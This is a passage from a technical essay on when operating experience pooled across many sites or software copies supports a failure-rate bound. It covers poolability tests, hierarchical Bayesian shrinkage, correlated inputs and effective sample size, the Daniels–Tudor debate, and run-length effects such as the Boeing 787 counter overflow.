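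The first failure in this fleet occurs at the bad site about five times in six, so the location of a failure would have helped identify that site. No failure occurred, and the supplier would need about 60,000 hours at the bad site, or nearly seven years, for a 95% chance of finding the problem.

### Testing whether the sites differ

US nuclear risk analysts have a standard test of homogeneity, which they call a test of poolability. Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling*, a help page for the laboratory's RADS software, describes it for failures over time and for failures on demand. For failures over time, suppose that site $i$ has $n_i$ failures in $t_i$ hours, and that the $C$ sites together have $N$ failures in $T$ hours. If all the rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate is $N/T$, and the expected number of failures at site $i$ is $e_i = t_i N/T$. The test statistic is

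$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{(n_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

If the rates are equal and the counts are large, $X^2$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $C - 1$ degrees of freedom, because the analyst loses one by estimating the rate from the $C$ counts. Analysts usually reject pooling if $X^2$ exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution. For demands, the sum covers both failures and successes at each site, and the degrees of freedom are again one fewer than the number of sites.

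Each site also has a Pearson residual, $(n_i - e_i)/\sqrt{e_i}$, which is positive if the site failed more often than expected. The residuals show which sites are responsible for a high $X^2$. The test does not account for order, so the laboratory recommends trend tests for comparing years.

*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) contains data on twelve plants, each observed for 24,000 hours, with 18 failures in total. One plant had seven failures, one had three, three had two, two had one, and five had none. The expected number is 1.5 at each plant, and $X^2$ is 30. The 95th percentile with 11 degrees of freedom is 19.7, so an analyst would reject pooling. The plant with seven failures has a residual of 4.5, and the other plants' residuals are all between −1.3 and 1.3.

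Without that plant, the remaining eleven pass, with an $X^2$ of 12 against a limit of 18.3. But dropping it and quoting the lower rate of the rest as the fleet's rate would be a mistake, because roughly one plant in twelve may be like that, and the next customer's plant could be too.

The test has little power when failures are few, so failing to reject homogeneity does not show that the sites have the same failure rate. The three Boeing planes have 42 failures in 2,920 hours, and their $X^2$ is 2.0, below the limit of 6.0. The test fits these data only roughly, because the hours for each plane stop at a failure. Proschan needed the rest of the fleet to show that the rates differed.

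Small counts also make the chi-squared approximation less reliable. RADS gives a mild warning if any expected count is below 1.0 and a stronger one if any is below 0.5. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, list 29 losses of offsite power from 23 sources of nuclear plant data, over 332 years of exposure. The test gives an $X^2$ of 31.9 for these data, just under the limit of 33.9. But eight of the 23 expected counts are below 1.0, and one of those is below 0.5, so a result this close to the limit, on either side, would mean little.

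The test doesn't work on the supplier's record, which contains no failures. When $N$ is zero, every expected count is zero, and each term in the sum is zero divided by zero. Such a record contains no information about whether failures would have been evenly spread, yet it is the kind a supplier most wants to pool.

One failure doesn't help much in testing whether sites fail at different rates. With 100 equal sites and a single failure, the expected count is 0.01 at each, and $X^2$ is exactly 99 whichever site failed. That is also the number of degrees of freedom and the mean of the chi-squared distribution, so the result is unremarkable. If two failures occur at the same site, $X^2$ rises to 198, above the limit of 123. The chi-squared table would put the probability of this at less than one in a million, but if the sites were alike, the chance of the second failure occurring at the same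 site as the first would be one in 100. That is still suspicious, and the analyst can calculate it directly without the table.

### Giving every site its own rate

An analyst who tests the sites for homogeneity treats them as identical if they pass and as unrelated if they don't. A *hierarchical model* avoids this all-or-nothing choice by giving each site its own rate and estimating how widely the rates vary.

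The usual version for failures over time combines two distributions. The rate $\lambda$ at each site is a random draw from a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Its mean is $\alpha/\beta$, and a small $\alpha$ means that the sites differ widely. Given its rate, a site's failures in $t$ hours follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of $x$ failures is proportional to $\lambda^x e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two gives

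$$\lambda^{\alpha+x-1}e^{-(\beta+t)\lambda}$$

which is another gamma distribution, with $x$ added to $\alpha$ and $t$ added to $\beta$. The estimate for the site is its mean:

$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\beta+t} = \frac{\beta}{\beta+t}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + \frac{t}{\beta+t}\cdot\frac{x}{t}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the mean rate for all sites and this site's own failures per hour. The other sites carry as much weight as $\beta$ hours of experience at this one. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each site's estimate towards the mean.

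The analyst still has to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In *empirical Bayes*, the analyst uses the values that make the whole fleet's record most probable. In a full hierarchical analysis, the analyst instead starts with a distribution over possible values, called a *hyperprior*, updates it with the fleet's record, and averages the site estimates over the updated distribution. The resulting intervals tend to be wider because they include uncertainty about $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

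With α = 0.5 and β = 250,000 hours, the mean rate is 2 failures per million hours. For a site with no failures in 10,000 hours, the estimated rate is 0.5/260,000, or 1.9 per million hours. For a site with two failures in the same time, it is 2.5/260,000, or 9.6 per million, five times as high. Dividing each site's failures by its hours would give rates of zero and 200 per million. Neither is believable for so short a record, and each has only 4% of the weight in the model's estimate.

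The estimate of 9.6 is also open to doubt. Under this model, a site has about one chance in 1,800 of failing twice or more in 10,000 hours, so such a result is a reason to question whether the site belongs to the population. The bad site in the earlier example had a rate of 50 per million hours. This gamma distribution gives a rate that high a probability of less than one in a million, and even after two failures the probability is below one in 10,000. A hierarchical model can miss an exceptional site almost as badly as simple pooling does if its distribution makes such sites extremely improbable.

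Shrinkage is milder in the power-loss data of Kelly and Atwood, who estimate α = 2.1 and β = 23 years. With these values, the formula gives the figures in the last column.

| Record of one source | Own rate per year | Pooled rate per year | Gamma-Poisson estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 event in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0 events in 26.3 years | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

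The site with one event in 3.9 years has a slightly higher observed rate than the site with five events in 21.5 years, but its pooled estimate is clearly lower, because one event in a short record is weaker evidence of a high underlying rate than five in a long one.

The choice of the gamma distribution matters little for these sources because they are fairly alike. In Kelly and Atwood's other example, failure data for digital control equipment, the sources differ by orders of magnitude. The mean rate was 0.09, in the units of the data, with a gamma distribution. With a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, and a broad hyperprior, it was 1.1, which is twelve times as high and above that distribution's own 95th percentile. The medians were 0.011 for the gamma and 0.007 for the lognormal, and the 95th percentiles were 0.43 and 0.55. The two models therefore give similar rates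 for most of the equipment, and their means differ because the mean is determined by very bad sources that are too rare to appear in the data.

The method also gives no useful estimate when no site has failed. The probability of the record is then a product of terms $(\beta/(\beta+t_i))^\alpha$, which gets closer to 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks or $\beta$ grows, so the best fit is a fleet that never fails. Bunea and colleagues report that an older form of empirical Bayes, which fits the gamma distribution to the mean and variance of the plants' rates, also does not work if every plant has zero failures, or if there are only two plants. They also found that its estimates were not conservative enough for a plant with a low observed rate among plants with high ones. A full hierarchical model does give an estimate for a fleet with no failures, but that estimate depends heavily on the hyperprior.

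*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* points out that, for a single system, nobody can really distinguish an inherently high failure rate from one that past failures have raised. For example, sites could all start out identical, each with the failure rate given by the gamma-Poisson formula, $(\alpha+x)/(\beta+t)$ after $x$ failures in $t$ hours. Every failure would raise the rate, perhaps because repairs do damage, and every hour without a failure would lower it. These sites would produce the same records, with the same probabilities, as sites with different constant rates drawn from the gamma distribution. The forecasts would also be the same, but the owner should investigate the site if its rate was always high, and the repairs if failures raised it.

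### Pumps at 95 nuclear plants

In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) used failure records from US nuclear plants to test whether a site should trust the fleet's figures over its own. They estimated each plant's failure rate using data from 1998 to 2000 and compared the estimate with the plant's rate from 2001 to 2015, which they treated as the truth.

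The slides that Gribok and colleagues presented with the paper cover 624 motor-driven pumps at 95 plants. The pumps failed 55 times in 9.3 million running hours in the early period and 168 times in 50.3 million hours in the later one. The slides also include records for five individual plants, which give the following failure rates per million hours.

| Plant | Failures and hours, 1998–2000 | Own rate, 1998–2000 | Rate, 2001–2015 |
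|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 54,939 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0 in 26,280 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0 in 88,101 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | 5 in 169,077 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| 95 | 3 in 139,222 | 21.5 | 4.9 |
| All 95 plants | 55 in 9.3 million | 5.9 | 3.3 |

At four of the five plants, the early fleet average of 5.9 was a better forecast than the plant's own record. Plant 94 had five failures when the average implied one, but its failure rate afterward was slightly below that average.

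Gribok and colleagues compared nine methods on five kinds of component. Three methods had the smallest typical errors: a flexible form of empirical Bayes that does not assume a gamma distribution; the James-Stein estimator, a simpler way of shrinking rates towards their mean; and the plain industry average. Their errors were sometimes about half those of estimates based on each plant's own records. The success of the industry average surprised the researchers because the data had decisively failed the poolability test.

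The two results are compatible. The test checks whether the plants differ at all, while the forecast depends on whether they differ by more than the noise in a short record. If a plant's true rate is $\lambda_i$, the estimate from its own record has a mean squared error of $\lambda_i/t_i$, and the fleet average has a squared error of about $(\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2$. The pumps average 5.9 failures per million hours, with an average record of 98,000 hours per plant, so the fleet average is the better guess for any plant whose true rate is between about 1.7 and 20 per million hours. Longer records would narrow that range.

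Outside the range, a plant does better with its own record. In Gribok and colleagues' table, the flexible empirical Bayes method made the estimate worse at 33 of the 99 plants with pumps, 13 of 34 with accumulators, 14 of 34 with air-handling units, 3 of 22 with chillers and 12 of 29 with compressors. The loss of accuracy could be especially large at a plant with an unusually high failure rate, because shrinkage pulls its estimate down towards the others. A longer journal version of the study, *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* (2020), added simulated data and also concluded that improvement is not guaranteed for every plant.

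The method of scoring probably flatters the plants' own records. A plant with no failures in either period gets a perfect score for an estimate of zero, although its pumps can certainly fail. One of the slides counts 38 plants where the pumps' own record was better, and only 13 of those had a nonzero rate. (A table in the same slides gives 33 plants, as the paper does.)

### The fleet, a known site and a new site

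Someone who quotes a failure rate from pooled experience may mean the average across the existing fleet, the rate at one particular site, or the rate at a site that has not opened yet. These three rates would be equal if all sites were alike.

The fleet's average failure rate is the easiest to support. A supplier needs it to plan spare parts or estimate next year's repair bill. A million hours without a failure support an upper bound on this average of 3 failures per million hours, however unequal the sites are, provided that their hours are independent and each site's share of the total does not change.

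A claim about a known site needs more justification. If its owner accepts no evidence from the other sites, 10,000 hours without a failure support only an upper bound of 300 failures per million hours. If the owner accepts the gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 250,000, there is a 95% probability that the site's rate is below 7.4 per million hours. Most of this fortyfold difference comes from accepting that the site is an ordinary member of the population, since the figure would be 7.7 even without the site's own 10,000 hours.

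For a new site, the number of sites matters as well as the number of hours. Suppose that sites come in two kinds, with the rates used earlier: good ones at 0.1 failures per million hours and bad ones at 50. If a share $q$ of all sites is bad, each site in the fleet gets through its $t$ million hours without failing with probability

$$(1-q)\,e^{-0.1t} + q\,e^{-50t}$$

The chance that the whole fleet stays clean is this probability raised to the power of the number of sites. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest $q$ consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. The table shows the result for three fleets with a million clean hours each.

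| Fleet | Pooled bound per million hours | Largest share of bad sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sites, 1,000 hours each | 3 | 6% |
| 100 sites, 10,000 hours each | 3 | 7% |
| 10 sites, 100,000 hours each | 3 | 25% |

The pooled bound is the same in all three cases, but a new site in the third fleet has up to a one-in-four chance of being bad, compared with about one in 14 in the second. From long records of ten sites, we can learn almost everything about those sites but not much about an eleventh. Bunea and colleagues describe the same limit in hierarchical models, where the hyperprior always influences the result if there are only about ten plants, however long they run.

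Real data also show that the rate at a new site is more uncertain than the average rate across sites. Kelly and Atwood's 23 sources had 29 losses of offsite power in 332 years, which gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.12 per year for the average rate. For a new source drawn from the same population, their hierarchical model gives a 90% interval of 0.02 to 0.20 per year, a tenfold range, even though they regard these sources as fairly similar to each other.

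Both the table and the model treat the new site as a random draw from the same population as the old ones. But suppliers often start with the customers who are easiest to serve. If the first 100 sites were all small plants with simple equipment, their record is weak evidence of how often the first large one will fail.

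## When operating hours count as independent evidence

Even if every site has the same failure rate, adding the hours requires their records to be independent. Three hundred copies of one program all contain the same faults, but they can still give independent evidence about how often those faults cause failures. The shared faults are therefore no reason to stop adding the hours. They do matter to anyone worried that all 300 copies will stop at once, because if one copy mishandles an input, the other 299 would mishandle it too.

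### Independent for a given failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define two events as independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning about one then leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Clean records from two copies don't satisfy this definition while the program's quality is unknown. For example, an assessor might think a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. The assessor would then give a copy a 67% chance of handling ten demands without failing. If the first copy does so, the program is more likely to be perfect, and the chance for a second copy rises to 83%.

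The first record affects the second forecast only by changing what the assessor believes about the program. If the assessor knew that the program fails on one demand in ten, the second copy's chance would be 35% whatever happened to the first. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. For clean records A and B and a failure rate λ, it means that

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \lambda) = P(A \mid \lambda)\,P(B \mid \lambda)$$

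Pooling requires only that the records be independent given λ. If they were also independent with λ unknown, one copy's hours would be no evidence about any other copy, and adding them would be pointless.

Identical copies are the best case for estimating a failure rate. If 300 teams had each written their own controller, a record with no failures would put an upper bound only on the average of the 300 failure rates, as it does for sites that differ. Identical copies with the same mix of inputs have a single failure rate, so every hour is evidence about all of them. The hours count as independent evidence only if the inputs the copies receive are independent.

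### One input sent to a thousand copies

Let p be the probability that a deterministic program fails on an input drawn at random from normal use. A tester draws one input and sends it to 1,000 copies, all starting in the same state. The copies either all succeed or all fail. The chance of 1,000 successes is therefore 1 − p, the same as the chance of one success from a single copy, so 1,000 successes rule out only values of p above 0.95 at 95% confidence.

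The tester then draws a separate input for each copy. The chance of 1,000 successes is now $(1-p)^{1000}$, and a run with no failures puts p below 0.003. This experiment counts as 1,000 tests, whereas the first counts as only one, although both used the same program and had the same number of successes.

The draws must be independent, but they can include the same input more than once. If 30% of real requests are identical, about 300 of the 1,000 draws will be that request. All 300 count, because that request also has a weight of 30% in p. A tester who removed the duplicates would be measuring the failure probability for a different mix of requests.

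A tester can deliberately make the inputs to each copy independent, but nobody does this for a working fleet. Controllers on the same electricity grid receive the same voltage dips, and people who use the same chatbot ask about the same news on the same morning. A real fleet of 1,000 copies therefore provides evidence equivalent to somewhere between one and 1,000 independent tests.

Successive inputs to a single copy are also similar. Most of the 36,000 readings a controller takes in an hour are nearly the same as the one before. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system that drifts into such a region may stay there and keep failing. A first failure can corrupt stored data and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also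 get harder for a while, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence.

### How many observations a fleet is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. Count each outcome as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that its variance is p(1 − p). The outcomes come in groups of m, for example the copies that run under the same conditions. Any two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, and outcomes in different groups are independent. The variance of the number of failures in one group is then

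$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. For n outcomes in total, the variance of the overall proportion of failures is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without correlation it would be p(1 − p)/n. The n outcomes therefore measure p only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

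If ρ is 0, every outcome counts. If ρ is 1, each group counts once, as when 1,000 copies receive the same input.

When all N copies belong to one group, the effective sample size is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.001, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 500 independent observations, a million to about 999, and a billion to slightly less than 1,000. The table shows how much the grouping matters for a million outcomes with the same ρ.

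| Outcomes in each group | Number of groups | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 910,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 |

Running the same copies for longer can therefore provide more evidence than adding copies. If a million copies share each day's conditions but the days are independent, one outcome per copy per day is worth 999 independent observations after one day and about 365,000 after a year. Running a thousand times as many copies would add almost nothing to the first day's 999.

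A correlation of 0.001 between failures is large when failures are rare. If each copy has probability p of failing and the correlation within a group is ρ, then once one copy has failed, the chance that another copy in its group fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at one in a million and ρ at 0.001, this is about one in 1,000, or a thousand times p.

For a program that responds partly at random, such as a language model, the value of ρ depends on how much the chance of failure varies between inputs. Let f(d) be the probability of failure on input d, as before, and suppose that every copy in a group receives the same input. Then

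$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,f(d)}{p(1-p)}$$

where the variance is over inputs drawn from normal use. A deterministic program has f(d) equal to 0 or 1, which gives ρ = 1. Consider instead a model that never fails on 99% of prompts and fails one time in ten on the rest. Its p is 0.001 and its ρ is about 0.1, so 1,000 runs on a single prompt are worth ten observations. They measure the failure rate on that prompt well, but there are many other prompts.

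The formula assumes groups of equal size, the same correlation for every pair within a group, and no correlation between groups. It also describes the precision of an observed failure proportion, so it is only a rough guide to a record with no failures. Two imaginary fleets, each with a million copies that each handle one request a day, show how rough it is. Each fleet has just had a day without failures.

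- In the first fleet, every copy receives the same request on one day in 1,000. On all other days, the copies' requests are independent.
- In the second fleet, nothing ever fails on 5% of days. On the other 95%, each copy has a separate 2% chance of failing.

Both fleets have a ρ of about 0.001 and an effective sample size of about 1,000, so the formula gives each a zero-failure bound of 0.3%. In the first fleet, the copies almost certainly received separate requests, and the clean day supports a bound of about 3 per million, so the formula's bound is too high by a factor of a thousand. In the second, the average failure probability is 1.9%, but one day in 20 is clean, so a single clean day cannot rule out that figure at 95% confidence. The formula's bound is too low for this fleet by a factor of six.

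An analyst also cannot estimate ρ from a record without failures. The usual method is to check whether failures occur together in the same groups more often than chance would produce. With no failures, the observed variance and covariance are both zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. A million successes could come from a million independent inputs and a very reliable program, or from one input repeated a million times and a program that fails on half of all inputs. One failure isn't enough either, because the analyst needs at least two to see whether they occur together. The analyst therefore needs other evidence, such as logs of the inputs or results from tests hard enough to make the copies fail often. Researchers can also use such tests to compare instances of an AI model.

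### Putting a probability on the doubt

An assessor who cannot estimate the correlation can still include the possibility of it in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, do this with a model that Klotz published in 1973. A system handles demands one after another. Each fails with probability x, and a failure follows a failure with probability λ. The outcomes are independent if λ = x. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in runs, and if it is smaller, they tend to alternate. The correlation between neighbouring outcomes is

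$$\rho = \frac{\lambda - x}{1-x}$$

and the chance of n successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1} = (1-x)\,\bigl(1-(1-\rho)x\bigr)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side comes from writing λ in terms of ρ. For small x, it means that n clean tests count as about (1 − ρ)n independent ones. With ρ = 0.001, a million tests count as 999,000, but a million outcomes in one group counted as 999. The difference arises because correlation fades quickly along Klotz's sequence, whereas every pair of outcomes in a group has the same correlation. In the sequence, the correlation is ρ between neighbours, ρ² between tests two places apart, and soon almost nothing.

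In this model, moderate correlation does little harm. Even at ρ = 0.9, a million clean tests provide as much evidence as 100,000 independent ones. But at λ = 1, they provide only as much as a single test, because the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests are run. As Salako and Zhao point out, a system that misses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands could then pass every test with a probability of up to 0.9999.

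The assessor has to supply a complete prior distribution for x, the probability φ₁ that successive outcomes are negatively correlated, and the probability φ₂ that they are positively correlated. The initial confidence that the system meets its target also has to lie between φ₁ and 1 − φ₂. The assessor doesn't have to say how strong any correlation would be. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in the target consistent with these beliefs. In their later paper, the assessor still supplies φ₁ and φ₂ but replaces the complete distribution with a lower limit on x, which may be zero, and the probability θ that x meets a goal ε stricter than the target b.

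In the first paper's examples, the target is again one failure in 10,000 demands. Three assessors begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets it, and each gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between test results and 5% to negative correlation. As tests without failure accumulate, their confidence at first rises almost as it would if they were certain the tests were independent, then peaks and falls towards zero. The more confident an assessor was at the start, the later their confidence diverges from what it would be under certain independence. The 5% on negative correlation makes no visible difference, because a long run of successes is evidence that successes and failures do not alternate.

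The following table applies the later paper's formula to its baseline example. The assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. The 5% doubt is illustrative.

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 5% on positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
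| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |

A million successes leave the assessor almost certain that the system is bad, which seems perverse. To get the lowest possible confidence, the method puts the whole 75% on a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵, which gives a system only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million independent tests. The method puts the 5% on a system that is slightly worse than the target and whose tests are perfectly correlated. That system nearly always passes, so after a million successes it is the only likely explanation left.

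The collapse is partly an artefact, because few people who believe that x is at most 10⁻⁵ would rule out a far lower value. If the assessor gives the program a real chance of being fault-free, confidence does not collapse but rises towards θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂), where θ is now the probability that the program has no faults. In Salako and Zhao's example of a reactor protection system, θ is 70%. With φ₂ at 5%, confidence cannot exceed 93%. To reach 99%, φ₂ would have to be about 0.7% or less.

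Perfect correlation is still a real concern, however. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that happen to be easy, a generator that never produces the triggering inputs, and a checker that misses failures. In a fleet, the equivalent might be a reporting line that nobody answers. In all these cases, the record would be clean even if the program were poor, and more hours of the same kind could not reveal the problem. φ₂ seems best read mainly as the probability of something like this. An assessor can reduce φ₂ by planting a known fault and seeing whether anybody reports it.

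How much the assumption of independence matters depends strongly on the assessor's other beliefs. After 100,000 clean tests, the 99% bound under independence is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the program may be fault-free, and 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor can say only that x may be as low as 10⁻⁵. Salako and Zhao find that assigning a 0.35% probability to positive correlation raises the second bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high. If the program has a 70% chance of being fault-free, the same doubt raises the first bound only to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. The assumption is therefore nearly harmless when the program has a serious chance of being fault-free and the doubt is well below 1%, but it can be dangerously optimistic for a large program that certainly has faults.

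A few failures can help build confidence, because a system that fails once and then succeeds for a long time cannot have perfectly correlated outcomes. Confidence can then approach certainty again. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars with a target of one fatal event per hundred million miles. Each failure still greatly increases the distance required, and consecutive failures increase it more. If the assessor's initial belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief that the cars meet the stricter goal, a few isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence permanently at zero.

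These results do not transfer directly to a fleet. In Klotz's model, each outcome depends only on the one before, and the dependence never changes. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model cannot represent periodic stress or the effect of an update. Copies that run side by side under the same conditions are more like a group than a sequence. The warning about perfect correlation applies to them too, but the reassuring result for moderate correlation does not.

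### Should anyone do this with software?

In January, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argued in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that it is "fundamentally flawed" to treat the runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. They allow an exception for something like a safety interlock that consists of pure logic and stores nothing. Littlewood and Strigini then defended statistical evaluation in a letter to the editor. In July, Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also defending it, that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the conditions of the model and so cannot show that the model is wrong.

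Daniels and Tudor's first example is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter and gives a wrong output when the counter returns to zero, so it works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Ladkin agrees that these runs are not Bernoulli trials. A trial needs a defined starting state, and programmers routinely reset the memory so that earlier runs cannot influence later ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that their 1997 guidelines already explained how to deal with stored state. The reply is sound, but if the tester resets the program before every run and the customer leaves it on for years, the test provides little evidence about how it will perform for the customer.

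Their second example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that every future date lies outside the range observed so far, so nobody was entitled to any confidence about how the program would handle future dates. Littlewood and Strigini call the inference a textbook mistake, because the assessor needs a proper sample of the dates on which the program will run.

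A fleet makes it much more tempting to mistake operating hours for independent evidence. If a million identical copies ran over the same four years, they would accumulate 35 billion failure-free hours, more than the 30 billion needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if they shared a fault triggered by the next day's date, they would all fail that day. Each extra copy would have added 35,040 hours to the total without testing any additional dates.

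The dispute over hidden functions is less one-sided. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after a particular series of keystrokes, and Daniels and Tudor point out that a malicious programmer could hide a trigger in the same way. Ladkin replies that if users hit the trigger at random, the failures fit the model like any others, but he concedes that modelling is difficult when the trigger does not arrive at random. An attacker chooses the moment and can send the trigger to every copy, so failure-free use by ordinary users puts no upper limit on the chance of a successful attack.

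Daniels and Tudor also observe that faults tend to be concentrated in a few components of a program. Ladkin sees no connection between this and the model, and he seems to be right, because the bound concerns how often inputs trigger faults, wherever in the code those faults are.

Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin most directly about pooling. They say that a million copies running for an hour each give no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin restates this in terms of trials and regards a million copies with one trial each as practically the same process as one copy with a million trials. Ladkin's answer holds for a system that returns to its initial state after every demand, provided the million copies receive independent demands. For a program that runs continuously, it does not settle whether an hour is a complete trial, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

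As an alternative, Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company makes a tool for this. They also point to nearly 30 years of aviation software developed under DO-178B and its successor. In that time, they say, no airliner in passenger service was lost because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, though a vague one. It also rather boldly pools operating experience from many different programs on many different aircraft. Daniels and Tudor themselves say that the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes implemented its requirements correctly. The requirements were wrong, so a proof that the program met them would not have helped.

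Rejecting statistics altogether would also leave some practical questions without a good answer. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have worked for decades without a software failure but predate IEC 61508. To use them in a new safety-critical application, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software under the standard's rules, and the new program would have no operating record. Statistical methods have also worked where their conditions hold. Littlewood and Strigini cite the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England, which needed a probability of failure on demand no higher than one in 1,000. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Independence is plausible for such a system because real demands are rare and may come a year apart.

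Daniels and Tudor therefore have not shown that the model is flawed, although Ladkin accepts that engineers have misused it. Daniels and Tudor are still right that the model's conditions are hard to meet for most software, and that a clean record looks the same whether or not those conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves come close to this position when they discuss operating systems. They treat one whole run, from start-up to shut-down, as a single trial, and its input is the complete timed sequence of everything that arrives during the run. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. They conclude that the statistics would apply only if exactly the recorded sequences recurred in future use, and they do not see how anyone could show that this will happen.

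That condition is stricter than it needs to be. An opinion poll is evidence about voters who weren't interviewed, and a record of past sequences can be evidence about new ones from the same source. But this still requires an argument, based on knowledge of the system and its surroundings, that the source is the same and that the copies sampled it independently.

For inputs like the date, Ladkin suggests separating the part of the program that depends on them and checking it by analysing the code. This works only if somebody knows about the dependence. The developer whose software stopped under GPS jamming did not know about it, and Ladkin describes a ship's radar whose manufacturer did not know that one small component relied on GPS for its timing.

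## Many short runs and one long run

Daniels and Tudor object to counting a million one-hour runs as evidence about a two-hour run, and their objection is still unresolved. The pooling formula treats a thousand copies running for one hour as equal to one copy running for a thousand hours, which is right only if a copy's failure rate does not depend on how long it has been running.

### Memorylessness

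Let $h(u)$ be the failure rate of a copy that started $u$ hours ago, and let $H(t)$ be the sum of that rate over the first $t$ hours of a run:

$$H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du$$

A run completes its first $t$ hours without failure with probability $e^{-H(t)}$. The chance of no failures is $e^{-N H(t)}$ for $N$ independent copies that each run for $t$ hours, and $e^{-H(Nt)}$ for one copy that runs for $Nt$ hours. These chances are equal for every $N$ and $t$ only if $h$ is constant.

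A constant rate makes the process *memoryless*. If $T$ is the time of the first failure, then

$$P(T > s+t \mid T > s) = \frac{e^{-\lambda(s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

so the $s$ hours already completed make no difference to the next $t$. Ladkin and Littlewood put it in terms of the mean time to failure. If that is X hours at the start, it is still X hours an hour later, and not X − 1.

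Software's failure rate may not be constant during a run, even though code doesn't wear out, because the program's state changes. Counters climb, memory fills up and rounding errors accumulate, and a restart usually clears them. An hour in the middle of a run begins in the state the earlier hours left, which is why Ladkin and Littlewood count everything from start-up to shut-down as a single trial.

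They make an exception for programs that return to their initial state at set points while operating. Each cycle then counts as a run. If a controller clears its memory completely every minute, a year of operation is about 526,000 runs. A thousand copies running for an hour then provide as much evidence as one copy running for a thousand hours.

For other programs, the pooled total is an average over run lengths. Let $n(u)$ be the number of runs that lasted at least $u$ hours. The chance of a clean record is

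$$\exp\left(-\int_0^\infty n(u)\,h(u)\,du\right)$$

and the total number of hours $T$ is the integral of $n(u)$ alone. The bound of $3/T$ therefore applies to an average of $h$ in which each run length counts in proportion to the number of runs that reached it. Lengths that no run reached have no weight at all, and the failure rate there could be anything.

### A counter that overflows after 248 days

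In May 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter in the generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If a crew powered up an aircraft's four main units together, all four would enter failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, regardless of the phase of flight.

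The directive does not give the counter's unit, but hundredths of a second would fit. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2³¹, which in hundredths of a second is 248.55 days.

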